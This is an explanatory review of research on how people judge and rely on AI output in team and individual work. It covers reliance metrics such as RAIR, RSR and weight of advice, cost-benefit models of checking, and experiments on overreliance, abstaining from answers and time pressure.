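# How people evaluate AI contributions during collaborative work

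## What it takes to evaluate an AI contribution, and how it is measured

An AI contribution is any material an AI system adds while people are working together on a task, such as an answer, a draft, a summary, a recommendation, or a message in the group's chat. Critical evaluation means judging whether the contribution is correct and suitable before using it, and acting on that judgment. Researchers have mostly studied this with one person and one AI system, and nearly all the standard measures come from that setting, but a team has more ways than a lone user both to catch an error and to lose track of it.

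Suppose a team of four has to decide whether a new booking system is ready to leave its trial. One member asks an AI system to summarize the forty-page trial report and pastes the summary into the team's shared document. The summary is accurate except that it gives the share of failed bookings as 2% instead of the report's 12%. To correct the error, someone has to notice a reason to doubt the figure, decide to check it, check it, and voice the doubt, and then the group has to act.

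### How a wrong figure survives

Nothing about the 2% looks wrong. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, produce false statements in the same fluent and often confident prose as true ones (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). The reason for doubt has to come from outside the text. A team member who answered the phones during the trial may remember a lot of complaints and find 2% surprisingly low. If nobody on the team has any expectation about the failure rate, nobody will catch the error at this point. Professionals can miss such errors too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six LLM-generated citations to cases that did not exist.

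The member who is surprised may still not check the report, because finding the right table takes time, the meeting is tomorrow, and the colleague who pasted in the summary has presumably read it.

If she decides to check, she compares the figure with evidence or with her own reasoning, and that can go wrong too. She may open the report at a table for the last week of the trial, when the failure rate really was 2%, and be reassured. Or she may ask the same AI system whether the figure is correct and take its "yes" as confirmation.

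If she finds the 12%, she then has to voice her doubt by telling the group that the summary may be wrong. She might only correct the number in her own notes, because the discussion has moved on or the colleague who supplied the summary is senior to her. Voicing the doubt changes nothing by itself. The group can list it as something to confirm later and approve the launch anyway, or correct the figure but keep the paragraph below it that describes the system as reliable.

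A team can be fairly good at every step in this chain and still leave most of its errors in place. If each step succeeded four times in five once the previous one had succeeded, the team would remove an error in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four in five is an invented figure, and in a real team several people can start down the chain, which improves the chances of removing the error.

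### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as a team does when it keeps the 2%. Underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right, and it can happen the same way. For example, a member might misremember the failure rate as 20% and argue for it with conviction, leading the group to remove a correct number. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

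These terms describe what people do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best choice available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without looking for or weighing contrary evidence. It is one cause of overreliance, but a person can also rely too much on an AI after weighing the evidence carefully and reaching the wrong conclusion. Someone with a strong automation bias will look competent as long as the AI is right, so measuring critical evaluation requires cases in which the AI is known to be wrong.

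### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

The simplest measure is the overreliance rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept. It doesn't distinguish people who gave up a right answer because of the AI from people who would have made the same mistake alone. To tell them apart, Schemmer and colleagues adopted a procedure from research on human advice. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again.

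The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, shows how two ways of counting classify these sequences.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Classified by advice and final answer only | Classified with the first answer included |
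|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
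| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

The stricter method drops every case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in such cases whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. The remaining cases yield two rates.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

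Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person holds firm against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

If a person starts with a wrong answer and receives correct advice in 20 cases, and switches to the advice in 14 of them, her RAIR is 14/20, or 0.70. If she starts with the correct answer and receives wrong advice in another 10 cases, and keeps her answer in 4 of them, her RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. A perfect evaluator would score 1 on both.

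The two rates have to be read together. Someone who ignores the content of the advice and switches at random in two thirds of all disagreements would get, on average, a RAIR of 0.67 and an RSR of 0.33. For anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, the two rates add up to about 1, however often they switch. The woman in the example reaches 1.10, so most of her seemingly respectable RAIR of 0.70 comes from a general habit of following the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally separates reliance, defined as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, from the difficulty of telling cases apart, and measures how much each lowers the payoff relative to the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task.

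The same calculation helps interpret the 2023 experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR. About 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that sorts items into categories. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong for half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%. Participants therefore gave way to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, almost as often as they gave way to right advice. They mostly kept their first answer, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Another group saw the words that had influenced the classifier highlighted in the text. Its RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, a statistically borderline difference, and its RSR was similar, at 69.5%. This looks like a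 modest gain in telling right advice from wrong.

Later experiments show that a single combined score can hide differences between how people handle correct and incorrect advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only listed influential features. They also lowered RSR by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation, so people were more easily persuaded by both correct and incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI system that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The entire gain came from cases in which the AI was right,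 so the explanations would not have helped a team catch the wrong figure in its summary.

Readers who compare papers also have to check the denominators, because the same behaviour can produce different overreliance rates. Suppose the woman in the example saw five more wrong recommendations that matched her own wrong first answer, and kept her answer all five times. She has now accepted 11 of 15 wrong outputs, an overreliance rate of 0.73. Leaving out the matching cases gives 6 of 10, or 0.60. Raees and Papangelis divide by all cases of initial disagreement, including those where the advice was right, which gives 6 of 30, or 0.20.

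For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A member of the booking team guesses from memory that 10% of bookings failed, reads 2% in the summary, and settles on 4%. Her weight of advice is (4 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10), or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the summary, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. It also leaves out the true rate, so it doesn't measure whether she showed good judgment in relying on the summary. The same 0.75 would increase her error from 2 percentage points to 8 if the true rate were 12%, but reduce it from 7 points to 1 if the true rate were 3%.

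### The trouble with agreement

Counting how often people follow an AI's recommendations does not measure how well they evaluate them. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. An AI system makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right, and a person follows seven of the ten. If she follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she follows all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, four of her decisions are correct. Her accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which recommendations she follows, but her agreement with the AI is always 70%. If she chose the seven at random, her accuracy would average 58%, lower than the AI's own 70%.

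Final accuracy alone is not a much better guide. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a person who follows half of the same system's recommendations and gets half her decisions right, then consider two forms of support that each raise her accuracy to 60%. With one, she follows only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, she follows 90%, and all her overrides are mistakes. If a study reported only accuracy, the two would look equally good. Accuracy was nonetheless the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Sixteen reported it, while thirteen reported overreliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight simple agreement.

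RAIR and RSR also have a weakness, because they require people to give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't work this way, since the AI's recommendation arrives with the task. They add that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, as the stubborn participants in the hotel-review experiment may have done. Nobody on the booking team wrote down a failure rate before reading the summary, and they would probably have read it differently if asked to do so. Asking for a first answer gives the cleanest evidence about how advice changes minds, but makes the task less like ordinary work.

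### Doubts that leave no record

A team that accepts the wrong 2% gets the same result whether nobody noticed the error or one member found the 12% and kept quiet. A team where nobody noticed needs help spotting errors, but better warnings about the AI would do little for a team where someone already had. Overreliance rates, RAIR and RSR cannot distinguish these two cases if researchers calculate them from the group's answers.

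*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more realistic team studies, and it has this limit. Twenty-three experienced trivia players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16, which ran on LLMs from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the bonus rounds, the players conferred and gave a consensus guess, saw two AI teammates' guesses with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt a right AI answer only 3.9% of the time.

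The researchers describe the 1.7% as a share of the times the humans started out right. These apparently include times when the AI was also right, so the figure is not comparable with an RSR. When both AI teammates agreed on the same wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%. More importantly, the data leave out any player who had the right answer but gave way while the team conferred, since only the consensus counts as the first answer. One of the researchers reviewed video recordings and coded the reasons that teams gave for their decisions, but this cannot capture what players thought and did not say.

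To find private doubts, researchers have to collect each member's own answer before and after the discussion. For example, the booking team might work through ten summaries, each with one wrong figure. At least one member privately notes a doubt in six cases, someone mentions it in three, and the group corrects the figure in two. The group misses eight of the ten errors, so its overreliance rate is 0.80. From the private notes, researchers can also see that someone had suspected a problem in four of those eight. The test would also need some correct summaries, because otherwise a team that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

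Few experiments come close to this. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, only one (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares groups with individuals, judging by their titles. Twenty used lay participants or paid online workers, and seven used simulated AI advice.

### Questionnaires, essays and edited drafts

Asking people how much they rely on an AI system is easy, but their answers are only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which means self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Trust ratings can stay almost the same when behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, while RAIR differed by nine percentage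 points. Questionnaires can still add to behavioural measures, because asking may be the only way to learn about a doubt that someone never acted on or mentioned.

Scored essays and reports have a different problem because the grade depends on more than how well the team evaluated the AI's contribution. An assessor can grade the booking team's final recommendation for accuracy and quality of argument, and that grade may be what the organisation cares about. But it also reflects how well the members write, how much they already knew, and whether the AI happened to be right. If the summary had contained no errors, a team that checked none of the numbers could have earned the same grade as a team that checked them all.

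Yet much AI output is now prose, which people rarely accept or reject whole. A reader may adopt an argument but reject its conclusion, or keep a draft's structure but replace half the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures don't work for such output, and they propose judging reliance partly by outcomes. Under their proposal, relying on the LLM is appropriate if the person achieved what they wanted, and overreliance if they did not. This may be the best available measure for career advice or fiction, where there is no correct answer to check against. It has the same weakness as the graded report, because a team that pastes in an unread summary and gets lucky counts as having relied appropriately.

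They also suggest measuring edit distance, the amount of change between two versions of a text. This tracks how much AI wording people keep, but not whether they evaluated it. For example, the booking team could rewrite every sentence of the summary and leave the 2% unchanged. Their proposal to plant known errors in AI text and record whether people open the sources fits critical evaluation better, because it measures checking directly. There is little work of this kind so far. Raees and Papangelis found that the field had developed its measures mostly on classification tasks with fixed right answers, and they describe suitable measures for generative AI as highly underexplored.

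## How people decide whether to check AI output

The member of the booking team who finds 2% surprisingly low can open the trial report or let the figure stand. Opening the report costs her a few minutes for certain, whereas letting the figure stand costs her something only if it is wrong. If she weighs the two, she will check when

perceived chance of error × loss if the error gets through > cost of checking

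Suppose a writer can check a figure from an AI in 5 minutes by finding the right table, and a wrong figure would mean 60 minutes of rewriting next week. If she thinks the chance of an error is 5%, checking prevents 3 minutes of rewriting on average (0.05 × 60), which is less than the 5 minutes it takes, so she skips it. At 20%, it prevents 12 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. Checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 5/60, or about 8.3%.

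She decides whether to check based on her own estimate of the error rate, which may differ from the true rate. If the system gets one figure in five wrong but she believes it is one in twenty, she skips a check that would have saved her 7 minutes on average. The calculation also assumes that a check always finds the error. If she would find only half of the errors, the average time saved by catching them halves, and the break-even error rate rises to about 16.7%.

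### Costs, stakes and a limited supply of effort

The effort needed to check AI output varies widely by task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, treats this effort, rather than the frequency of errors, as the main limit on what a firm can usefully deploy. Confirming a field that a tool has extracted from a document takes much less effort than extracting it, so the tool saves work even if someone reviews every output. In judgement-heavy work, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so the tool saves little. The analysis therefore recommends asking vendors whether users can trace a system's citations. A page number beside the 2% might cut the booking team's check from five minutes to one, which would lower the break-even point from 8.3% to 1.7%.

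The worked example counts only lost time, as does *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the work of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The paper suggests also counting money, emotional strain and risk, and requiring some checks on high-stakes actions however accurate the system seems. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, gives each topic a stakes value between 0 and 1, with medicine at 0.95, finance at 0.85 and casual explanations at 0.20. Its simulated users can accept, verify or discard an item, and each check uses up part of a limited supply of effort. A real reader with twenty AI summaries to get through also has limited effort, and may skip a check that would be worth making if it were the only one.

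### Why the chance of error looks small

Past reliability lowers the perceived chance of error, and Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, offers a simple formula for how this might happen:

Perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + outputs seen to be right) ÷ (κ + outputs seen)

Here κ is the weight a person gives to what she has heard about the system, measured as a number of outputs. Suppose a colleague tells the team member that the system is right 80% of the time, and she gives this as much weight as ten outputs she has checked herself. If she then checks 15 outputs and all are right, her estimate rises to (8 + 15) ÷ 25, or 92%. She now puts the chance of error at 8%, just under her break-even point, so she stops checking.

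Trattner's model describes training exercises in which people learn after every claim whether the AI was right, but at work they often don't find out. An unchecked figure that causes no visible trouble looks like a correct one, so the team member could reach 92% without having seen 15 right answers. The model is based on theory and simulation, with no new data from participants, but it builds on older research on automation. That research found that people monitored an aid less once it had proved reliable, and that people who had experienced its failures checked it more than people who had only heard about them. Trattner also expects people to check less when checking takes more effort, and more when they are confident in their ability to judge the evidence.

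In a 2022 field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*. He randomly gave them recommendations from an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no AI, and told them beforehand which they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and outperformed those with the 85% AI, who worked faster and delegated more to it.

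This reversal can occur even when recruiters choose sensibly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful reading catches half of the AI's errors. It would raise accuracy from 75% to 87.5% with the worse AI, a gain of 12.5 points, and from 85% to 92.5% with the better AI, a gain of 7.5. If recruiters think the effort is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 10 points, those with the worse AI will read carefully and reach 87.5%, while those with the better AI will accept its choices and stay at 85%. An employer might still want everyone to read carefully, because recruiters do the reading but the employer bears most of the loss from a bad hire.

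### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Users of a chatbot usually have to guess how accurate it is. In Shaw and Nave's experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants had to guess the accuracy of an assistant that the researchers had secretly rigged. The task was a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each invite a quick wrong answer. The best known asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

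Participants answered seven reworded questions of this kind. Some had no assistant, while others could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and about equally often, with a short explanation each time. In Study 1, a laboratory study of 359 people, those with access consulted it on a little over half of the questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

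Study 3 had 450 participants, recruited online. To encourage some of them to be careful, the researchers gave them $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. The table's middle three columns give the share of correct answers, including answers given when people chose not to consult the assistant.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Wrong advice rejected, when consulted |
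|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

In Study 1, right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14 (the abstract gives 15). Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny, but they did not observe the scrutiny directly. The wrong advice was the tempting wrong answer to each question, and people without an assistant got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of those who "followed" wrong advice must therefore have reached the same answer themselves, perhaps after thinking about it. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the 79.8% rate of following wrong advice, because it compares people with and without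 the assistant.

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rejection of wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they had not become more suspicious of advice in general. As with RAIR and RSR, the rates of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice would add up to about 100% for people who couldn't tell right advice from wrong. They add up to 107.6% in the unpaid group and 134.5% in the paid group.

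The cost-benefit account fits this improvement. The unpaid group lost nothing by being wrong, so they had little reason to do even a quick check of the arithmetic. Payment raised the loss from a wrong answer, and feedback gave people evidence about how often they and the assistant erred. The experiment changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated. Even with payment and feedback, people followed most of the wrong advice, and their accuracy was about 19 points lower with wrong advice than without the assistant, compared with 12 points lower in the unpaid group. Payment and feedback helped people solve the problems at least as much as they protected them from the assistant's mistakes.

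### Giving up "I don't know"

People who can't easily check an answer can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when an AI answer is available. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and their AI assistant, which ran on the language model Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

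In Study 1b, with 310 participants, people without the assistant declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with it declined 3%. In an earlier version with a live assistant, the rate fell from 36% to 6%. Across the conditions without payment, people with AI advice answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. People with advice must therefore have replaced some of their own right answers with the assistant's wrong ones, as well as using it to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 75.9 on a 100-point scale with the assistant and 29.6 without it.

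Financial incentives changed this only a little. In Study 3, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder at every question. Answering therefore paid only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. Of all six questions, participants without AI declined 41% and got 27% right, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents. Those with access to AI declined 8% and got 16% right, a loss of about 36 cents. The incentives did make people consult the assistant less, on an average of 4.53 questions out of six instead of 5.27.

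Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right has some reason to expect a right answer about a film, and would enter it without checking for the same reason that the booking team accepts a summary. The researchers favor the explanation that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They acknowledge that their experiments don't separate this effect from ordinary trust. The experiments also don't separate it from the possibility that having an answer ready makes people less reluctant to commit to one.

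In one experiment, the advice appeared automatically, so nobody had to ask for it. Without payment, people declined 35% of the questions when no advice appeared and 1% when it did. This setup is closer to the booking team's situation, since three of its four members never asked for a summary.

### Trust, confidence and the enjoyment of thinking

People can disagree about whether the same AI output needs checking. In the first reasoning experiment, participants who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, consulted the assistant less and scored better on the questions where it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, however, they were not reliably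 less likely to follow wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, one of which added a time limit, they did find that these participants resisted wrong advice more. Higher scores on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were also associated with more resistance.

These traits correspond to different parts of the inequality. Trust lowers the perceived chance of error, while a person who enjoys working through a problem finds checking less of a burden, and one who is good at it is more likely to find the mistake. The evidence is correlational, though. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so trust may have affected whether they checked, but seeing confident answers during the task may also have raised their trust.

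Evidence from workplaces comes mainly from people's accounts of their own behaviour. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises the survey's findings on confidence. Workers who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it, or to evaluate the output, reported more. General trust in generative AI did not predict critical thinking.

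That last result need not conflict with the reasoning experiments, because a worker can trust AI in general and still doubt it on a particular table of figures. Only doubt about the particular output enters the inequality. The survey cannot show that confidence reduced anyone's checking, because people may remember a task as needing little thought when the AI did it well. As noted earlier, self-reports of reliance also match behaviour only loosely.

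In Akgun and Toker's own survey of 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, students' confidence in working with the AI and in their own thinking did not directly predict whether they reported evaluating its output. Both kinds of confidence were related to how much practical experience students had with the AI. That experience predicted critical thinking only indirectly, through the habits of dividing and coordinating work with the tool and reworking what it produced. The survey measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about evaluating output, so it cannot distinguish a student who verified every source from one who paused over a sentence.

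Using AI advice also changes people's confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. The advice was a plan from an early-2024 version of GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 200 people, those who were more confident in the AI and less confident in themselves were more likely to ask for the advice. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received it, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

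The researchers had removed a key step from every AI plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed the gap, despite a notice that AI can make mistakes and a $10 bonus for the most complete plan. An omission is harder to catch than a wrong figure because nothing on the page looks doubtful. Readers can find the gap only by thinking through what a complete plan would contain, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Readers who miss it and finish more confident than they began have less reason to check next time.

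### What people check for

An answer can also be unsuitable for reasons other than being wrong. In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, Lee and Yu (2026) built a chatbot for 44 students working on course projects. After each suggestion, the chatbot asked the students whether they would accept or adapt it and why. The researchers identified eight criteria in the students' written reasons: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the task, personalisation, practicality, creativity, ethics and bias.

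Some criteria for judging AI output take much less effort to apply than others. A trainee teacher can see at a glance that a suggested activity won't fit into her lesson, but she may need a textbook to find out whether the accompanying explanation is correct. A reader who rejects an impractical suggestion and rewords an irrelevant one has evaluated the output, and may feel she has done so thoroughly, even if she hasn't checked any facts against a source. Similarly, a booking team could cut an AI-written summary to one page and tailor it to the managers who will read it without checking whether it is accurate.

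The list contains reasons students gave when the chatbot asked for them, so it doesn't show what they would have considered unprompted. The chatbot also offered no option to reject a suggestion, so students who thought one was useless had to call their response an adaptation. The data cannot show how often that happened.

### When not checking is reasonable

Most of the evidence on wrong advice comes from assistants too inaccurate for anyone to keep using. The assistant in the reasoning experiments was wrong about half the time, and the one in the film experiments was almost always wrong. Current models do much better, even on some of the film questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on those questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline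 as much when the advice is usually right.

People in the reasoning experiments benefited from the assistant overall. In Study 1, their accuracy was 71.0% when the assistant was right, 31.5% when it was wrong, and 45.8% without it. If the assistant is right half the time, average accuracy with access to it is therefore 51.3%, and access improves accuracy as long as the assistant is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer about 69% of the questions correctly. They would probably follow a better assistant more often, which would raise their accuracy further, but they would catch fewer of its mistakes. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

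Average accuracy weights every mistake equally, which is reasonable for trivia and puzzles but not for a launch decision. Skipping a check is clearly sensible only when errors are both rare and quick to fix. If an AI system has a 2% chance of garbling a sentence in an internal email, and fixing it would take 10 minutes, a check is worth 12 seconds, so almost nobody should spend five minutes on it. If the same 2% chance applies to a figure that could lead to a botched launch and 40 hours of repairs, a check is worth 48 minutes.

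Checking also has benefits that the inequality leaves out. According to *When Should Users Check?*, as AI agents improve, the value of verification lies less in catching frequent errors and more in keeping users' trust in line with the system's real performance. Suppose a team checks every twentieth summary against its source. Each check may not be worth the effort for that summary alone, but it gives the team a better estimate of the error rate across all the summaries, and every later decision about checking depends on that estimate.

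Trattner also counts practice as a benefit of checking. In his model, each attempt to check a claim strengthens the rule a person needs to judge similar claims later, while copying a right answer and then reading an explanation strengthens it much less. People who use an assistant that is always right could therefore end up worse at judging claims without it than people who use one they know to be fallible. If so, months of reasonable decisions not to check would make later checks slower and less likely to find errors. This prediction still needs to be tested experimentally.

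## How time pressure changes reliance on AI

A deadline raises the chance of error at which checking becomes worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 5-minute check could save a writer 60 minutes of rewriting next week, so checking was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 8.3%. Suppose she now has a meeting in half an hour, and each minute before it is worth three minutes next week. The check then uses time worth 15 minutes next week, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 25%.

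People under time pressure may accept more wrong AI output. But a deadline also leaves them less time to work out their own answer, and asking an AI system takes time too. A deadline can affect how often people consult the AI, how often they follow its advice, and how often they get the right answer, and it can increase one of these while decreasing another.

### Thirty seconds per question

Study 2 of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* measured all three. Its 485 participants answered the same kind of reasoning questions as in the other two studies, with the same rigged GPT-4o assistant. The study randomly assigned 228 of them a 30-second countdown for each question and gave the other 257 no time limit. Participants answered one of the seven questions, placed at random, without the assistant.

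| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant, when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice, when consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers, assistant available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Correct answers, no assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit lowered accuracy by 13 or 14 percentage points, with or without the assistant. It hardly changed how often people consulted the assistant or how often they followed its wrong advice. People followed correct advice less often under the limit, but the test for a difference between correct and wrong advice was not significant (p = 0.102). In both groups, the rates of following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice add up to about 100% (105.7% without the limit and 95.1% with it), as they would if people could hardly tell correct advice from wrong.

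Some of the lost accuracy may come from timeouts rather than worse thinking. Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if the time ran out, so the 32.6% combines people who gave a wrong answer with people who gave none. Timeouts might also explain part of the drop in following right advice, since someone who read a correct answer in the chat but didn't enter it in time had not followed it.

It would be easy to come away from the paper believing that deadlines make people surrender to AI. In an analysis that pooled all three studies, Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased cognitive surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. The ratio covers questions on which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, and it compares those who adopted the wrong answer with those who rejected it and answered correctly. Under the time limit, the second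 group shrank by about 12 points to 6.2%. But the share who rejected the advice and still got the question wrong grew by about 8 points to 13.8%. By subtraction, the share who adopted the wrong answer rose only from about 76% to 80%. Most of the change in the odds therefore came from people who resisted the assistant but failed to solve the problem. (The 80% is higher than the 72.3% in the table, although only Study 2 had a time limit, so the two analyses must have counted some questions differently, perhaps the timeouts.)

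The paper also claims that the assistant reduces the effect of deadlines when its advice is correct. With correct advice, people who consulted it at least twice got 80.0% of the questions right without a time limit and 71.3% with one. With wrong advice, they fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. People who consulted it once or never fell from 51.5% to 34.0%, about twice as many points. This makes sense, because people who take an answer from a chatbot do less reasoning that time pressure could disrupt. But participants chose how often to consult the assistant, and the frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so the comparison doesn't show how the assistant would affect everyone.

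A deadline also lowers the accuracy an assistant needs to be worth using. With no time limit, people scored 46.9% on their own, and frequent users would match that with an assistant that was right about 44% of the time. With a 30-second limit, the unaided score was 32.6%, and an assistant that was right about 35% of the time would be enough. Someone in a hurry who relies on a mediocre assistant may be making a reasonable choice, even though she will repeat more of its mistakes than she would have made alone.

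### Advice that arrives with the task

Participants in that experiment had to open a chat and ask for help. Many workplace systems show recommendations unprompted, and two older experiments found a different result in that setting. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had its own on-screen list of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The list contained everything participants needed, but took about a minute to work through.

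The AI was simulated. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best medicine 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and it gave a short reason. Its accuracy was 0.70, counting a second-best medicine as half a point. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In the timed groups, a 60-second timer turned red when it ran out and continued into negative numbers, but people could still answer. A second timer counted down the whole session.

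In the second experiment, 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the timers. Overreliance here is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants gave as their final answer.

| | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
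| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

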